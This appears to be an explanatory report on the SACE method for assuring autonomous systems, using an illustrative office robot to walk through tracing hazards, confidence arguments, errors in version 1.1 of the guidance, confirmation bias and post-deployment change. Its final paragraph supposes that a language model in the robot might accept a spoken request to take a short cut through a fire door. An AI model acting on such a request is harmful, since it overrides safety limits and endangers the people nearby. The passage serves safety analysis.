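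| Question | SACE | SACRED |
|---|---|---|
| When does the team complete the SOC? | Stage 3, before the detailed design | Step 7, at the end |
| Where do requirements come from? | The hazardous scenarios, through the SOC | The hazards, with help from drivers and past incident reports |
| What does design assurance involve? | Justifying and reviewing the actual design | Comparing the hypothetical system with available technology |
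| Is there a separate verification stage? | Yes | No |

Leaving verification out is reasonable, because the train doesn't exist yet and can't be tested. Finishing the SOC last is riskier, because a team that already knows what the available cameras can do may define safe operation as whatever those cameras can achieve. For example, an office robot team with a 5 m sensor might decide that 5 m is far enough, even though the robot needs 7.3 m when a person is approaching on a wet floor.

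Interviewing drivers is a good idea that SACE users could borrow. A post-room worker who has pushed a trolley round the building for ten years will know which doors people burst out of. But Hunter and colleagues present SACRED as an introduction and report no results from applying it.

### What York's statements about uptake show

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy reports that experts from the maritime, healthcare and automotive industries spoke at its symposium, which included sessions on SACE and AMLAS. People from Bosch, NHS Digital and Britain's defence laboratory also reviewed an early draft of the guidance. This is evidence of interest, but it doesn't show that any of these organisations has completed a SACE safety case.

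Version 1.1 of the guidance, which came four years after version 1, still refers to "planned case studies", and Hawkins and colleagues ask readers to try the method and share their experience. The insulin pump, farm robot and excavator in the guidance are illustrations, and published applications in health care, farming and mining are hard to find. Some related maritime work uses other methods. Wei and colleagues use an underwater vehicle as a case study for their own approach, ACCESS, and Twomey develops a separate set of models for managing risk in a thesis on maritime autonomy.

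A team that adopts SACE should expect to work out many of the practical details itself. It could start by taking one hazardous scenario through all eight stages. This would reveal missing templates and unclear responsibilities while they are still easy to fix.

### Following one scenario through the documents

It is better for an assessor to start on a SACE safety case by following one hazardous scenario from the ODM to the test results, because an assessor who reads the case from the first page to the last will see each document in isolation.

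Suppose the office robot is following its planned path on a wet floor and keeps its speed and direction while somebody walks towards it. The letters in this table are SACE's document labels, and the figures are illustrative, as before.

| Document | What the assessor should find |
|---|---|
| ODM [B] | Wet floors with braking of 0.6 m/s², and people walking at up to 1.5 m/s |
| Operating scenarios [E] | The robot travels along a corridor while somebody approaches |
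| Decision analysis report [WW] | A row in which the person is there and the robot carries on at the same speed |
| Hazardous scenarios [XX] | The same combination, without a cause |
| SOC [L] and its justification [M] | The robot stops at least 0.5 m away, with a calculation showing that it can |
| Tier requirements [Q] and their justification [R] | Perception reports the person within 7.3 m, and the response times add up to no more than 0.4 s |
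| Tier design [W] and safety analysis report [BB] | Sensors with enough range, and an analysis of what happens if they place the person too far away |
| Verification plan [ZZ], log [SS] and results [TT] | 30 stops on a wet floor in front of an approaching dummy, with a smallest gap of 0.54 m |

Every entry looks reasonable, but the plan doesn't specify how fast the dummy moves. If the testers moved it at 1.0 m/s, a robot that first detects people at 5.9 m would still stop more than 0.5 m from it and pass. If somebody walked towards the same robot at 1.5 m/s, the robot would still be moving at about 0.3 m/s when they collided. The assessor can find this problem by tracing the walking speed from the first document to the last.

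The assessor should then trace an event in the test evidence back through the earlier documents. The robot's log records that a wheel sensor came loose and the testers repeated four stops. The assessor should check whether the safety analysis report includes a loose wheel sensor and whether there is a requirement for the robot to detect one. The SOC should specify what the robot does next, and the ODM should mention the door thresholds that may have shaken the sensor loose. If the testers fixed the sensor but nobody updated the earlier documents, the project's feedback isn't working.

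Working backwards also reveals requirements that nobody can explain. For example, the robot may have a speed limit outside the canteen that doesn't trace to any hazardous scenario. Either the requirement is unnecessary, or somebody knew about a hazard that isn't on the list. The assessor should find out which before a developer removes the limit.

One trace is a small sample. Suppose a safety case has 40 hazardous scenarios and the chain is broken for four of them. The table shows the chance of finding at least one broken chain if the assessor chooses scenarios at random:

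| Scenarios traced | Chance of finding a broken chain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 43% |
| 10 | 70% |

An assessor can improve these odds by also choosing scenarios where problems are more likely, such as one the team added late, one in which stopping is dangerous, or one that depends on a learned component, since SACE has no pattern for joining its argument to AMLAS. The assessor should still pick at least one scenario at random, and the team shouldn't know in advance which one.

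### Checking the confidence arguments

After the traces, the assessor should turn to the assurance claim points. SACE has a pattern for each of five documents, but its instructions about who should check them vary:

| Document | Evidence from checking it | Who should do the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Operating context | ODM validation report [C] and scenario validation report [F] | A range of experienced stakeholders, for the scenarios |
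| Hazardous scenarios | Validation report [YY] | An independent reviewer, suggested as one option |
| SOC | Justification report [M] | Stakeholders, often including the developers, who should give an independent view |
| Requirements at each tier | Justification report [R] | Not specified |
| Design at each tier | Design review report [Z] | Somebody independent of the design work |

SACE firmly requires independence only for the design review. A team can most easily approve its own work on the requirements at each tier, so an assessor should find out who wrote the justification report and who checked it.

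Assessors can use the traces to test these arguments. If a trace turns up a trolley missing from the ODM, the claim that the ODM includes every relevant element is false. Adding the trolley corrects only that omission, so the assessor also needs to know why the validation missed it. If every reviewer was a robotics engineer, they probably missed other things too, and somebody should repeat the review with cleaners and office staff.

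The assessor should also look for recorded assurance deficits. A confidence argument without any is suspicious, because no team knows everything about an office. A long list isn't necessarily reassuring either. Recording that the team did not observe the building in winter, for example, is useful only if someone has explained why winter coats and wet shoes won't matter, or has arranged to find out whether they do.

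A sixth assurance claim point, for the definition of "sufficiently safe", has no pattern, so a team that only works through the patterns may leave this part of the safety case empty.

### Errors to correct in version 1.1

Version 1.1 of the guidance contains wrong labels and cross-references. These errors don't change the method, but some could lead a project team to put work in the wrong document or fill in the wrong claim.

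| Where | What is printed | What it should be | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity 6 | Decision points come from Activity 3 | Activity 5 | The team looks in the operating scenarios, where nobody has marked the decision points yet |
| Activity 24 | Transition results go in [LL] | [KK] | The results end up in the record of the risks that stakeholders accept |
| Activity 25 | The strategy is [NN] and its justification is [MM] | The other way round | A reviewer looking for the justification finds only the strategy |
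| Stage 8 text | Use G8.2 for testing and G8.6 for formal verification | G8.1 and G8.2, as in the diagrams | A team that only runs tests fills in the claim about formal verification |
| Stage 8, contents of the verification plan | The considerations belong in the "verification log" | The verification plan | The team justifies its test coverage after testing |
| Stage 8 testing diagram | The test cases are in [RR], the strategy | [ZZ], the plan | An assessor looks for test cases in the wrong document |
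| Stage 5, runtime monitoring | The hazardous scenarios are [G] | [XX] | Engineers looking for the monitor's limits find an argument pattern |
| Explanation of G7.1 | The boundary assessment report is [I] | [II] | The evidence link leads to the Stage 2 pattern |

The mistake about the log probably matters most, because a team that follows this sentence literally could merge the plan and the log again. Separating them was one of the main improvements in the 2026 version.

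Several references to stages are also wrong. The guidance cites Stage 4 for the SOC and Stage 2 for the criteria on acceptable risk, but both are in Stage 3. Activity 27 describes the out-of-context argument as showing that the team has identified the hazardous scenarios correctly, a sentence that seems to come from Stage 2. The caption of the Stage 6 pattern labels it [F] instead of [DD]. There is no document [CC], so teams don't need to look for it.

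A project can handle these errors by writing a one-page list of corrections and citing it in the safety case. The project should write the list before entering the labels into a requirements database, because software will follow a wrong link even when it makes no sense.

### Filling in a pattern without thinking

Patterns can encourage developers to fill in blanks without thinking. For example, a developer with 40 elements in the ODM could take a few minutes to generate 40 copies of claim G1.3, one for each element's level of detail, and cite the same document in all of them. The diagram would look thorough even though nobody had considered whether the robot can detect frosted glass.

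An assessor can check whether a branch of the argument is specific to an office robot by replacing "office robot" with "lawnmower" throughout. "The design decisions at this tier are appropriate" still sounds plausible, so it contains nothing specific to the robot. "The robot needs an ultrasonic sensor because its lidar can't detect the glass wall by reception" would not make sense for a lawnmower.

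Hawkins and colleagues expect a real project to need a more detailed argument than the patterns provide, but one that keeps the same characteristics. A safety case that consists only of completed patterns therefore falls short of the guidance.

The best available evidence is still two 2011 case studies in which Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues tried York's earlier software patterns. The favourable results show that patterns can be useful on real projects, but they don't show how patterns affect a hurried team with no connection to the patterns' designers. A stronger test would be to give two groups the same robot, with several known hazards, and let only one group use the patterns. If that group found fewer hazards than the other, the objection would be right.

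A common starting point is still useful. An assessor who knows the pattern can see at once if a developer has left out the branch on hazardous failures, which would be harder to notice in an argument with a completely new structure. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025), a report of a workshop with six British regulatory and safety bodies, also describes plans by CRADLE to develop reusable assurance patterns. CRADLE is a robotics partnership between the engineering company Amentum and the University of Manchester.

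### Looking only for supporting evidence

Safety cases also encourage confirmation bias, as the Nimrod review warned. All eight SACE patterns start with a favourable claim, such as that the team has identified all the hazardous scenarios, and then require evidence to support it, with no place for evidence against it.

SACE does have teams look for problems. In Stage 2, the analyst reviews decisions that could hurt somebody, and in Stage 6, the team considers how each part of the design might fail. The bias is more likely to affect the arguments about whether this work was good enough, because a team that has spent six months listing hazardous scenarios won't be eager to find another one.

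One remedy is to ask somebody outside the team to argue the opposite, that the robot can hurt somebody in a way that isn't on the list. This person could spend a day in the building with the robot and some packages, with permission to be uncooperative. If they find a new hazardous scenario within a few hours, the list needs more work. If they find nothing all day, a record of everything they tried is better evidence than another signature on the validation report.

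The team can also decide before each test what result would change its mind. If it writes down that a gap of less than 0.5 m means redesigning the brakes, the team will find it harder to blame a gap of 0.48 m on an odd patch of floor.

### What happens after deployment

The most serious practical objection to SACE is that it stops at deployment, although its top claim covers the system's whole life. Twomey argues that hazard identification for crewless vessels has to continue throughout the life of the system, in normal operation, foreseeable abnormal events and emergencies. This applies to the office robot too, because a company might, without telling the robot's developer, replace its carpets, start a crèche or let staff bring dogs to work.

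An annual review could be far too slow, even for a small fleet. The Stage 1 trial could rule out only that unlisted scenarios occur more than about once every 200 hours. If that were the true rate, ten robots each working 2,000 hours a year would meet about 100 such scenarios a year, or roughly two a week.

SACE's documents at least show what a team has to reopen when something changes:

| What happens in service | Where to start |
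|---|---|
| A robot meets something that isn't in the ODM | Stage 1 |
| A robot makes a decision that nobody analysed | Stage 2 |
| Staff start walking faster than the ODM assumes | Stage 1, then the SOC and detection requirements |
| The supplier replaces the camera | Stages 5 and 6, then the detector's AMLAS argument |
| An update changes the braking software | Stage 6, then the tests |

Other methods, such as the operational claim points proposed by Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, can help with the parts that SACE leaves out. Wei and colleagues use software to evaluate an assurance case while the system is running. For the robot, such software could compare measured walking speeds with the limit in the ODM and flag every argument that relies on that limit. But it could check only what the robot records, so somebody would still have to investigate a complaint from a person who jumped out of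 the way of a robot that never detected them.

### What UL 4600 and the BIG Argument add

UL 4600 is a standard for evaluating safety cases. It sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address, including issues after deployment, but leaves the development process to the developer. SACE provides a process and argument patterns, so a team could build its safety case with SACE and then use UL 4600 to look for missing topics, such as maintenance.

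Mulvana and colleagues chose SACE for the glovebox after considering UL 4600 and the Safety-Critical Systems Club's objectives. They wanted a complete process for developing the autonomous parts that wasn't tied to one industry and fit well with existing safety practice. They describe UL 4600 as a standard for automotive development, though its title, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, is broader. Two of the SACE authors also contributed to their paper, so a team in another industry should make its own comparison.

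The BIG Argument is a newer, broader approach from York. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, it builds on three of the centre's frameworks, including SACE and PRAISE, a method for arguing that a system is ethically acceptable. SACE takes the definition of acceptable risk as given, but a team using BIG would have to include ethical reasoning in the safety case. For example, if half of the office robot's failures involved wheelchair users, who make up only 1% of its encounters, the team would have to address whether that distribution is fair as well as whether the total number of failures is low enough.

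BIG also addresses foundation models, which are large AI models that can do many tasks. Suppose the office robot used a language model to understand spoken requests. Somebody might tell the robot to take a short cut through a fire door, and the model might accept the request. A SACE team could add spoken requests to the ODM and analyse that decision in Stage 2. It would be much harder to list everything else people might ask, or everything the model might do in response.
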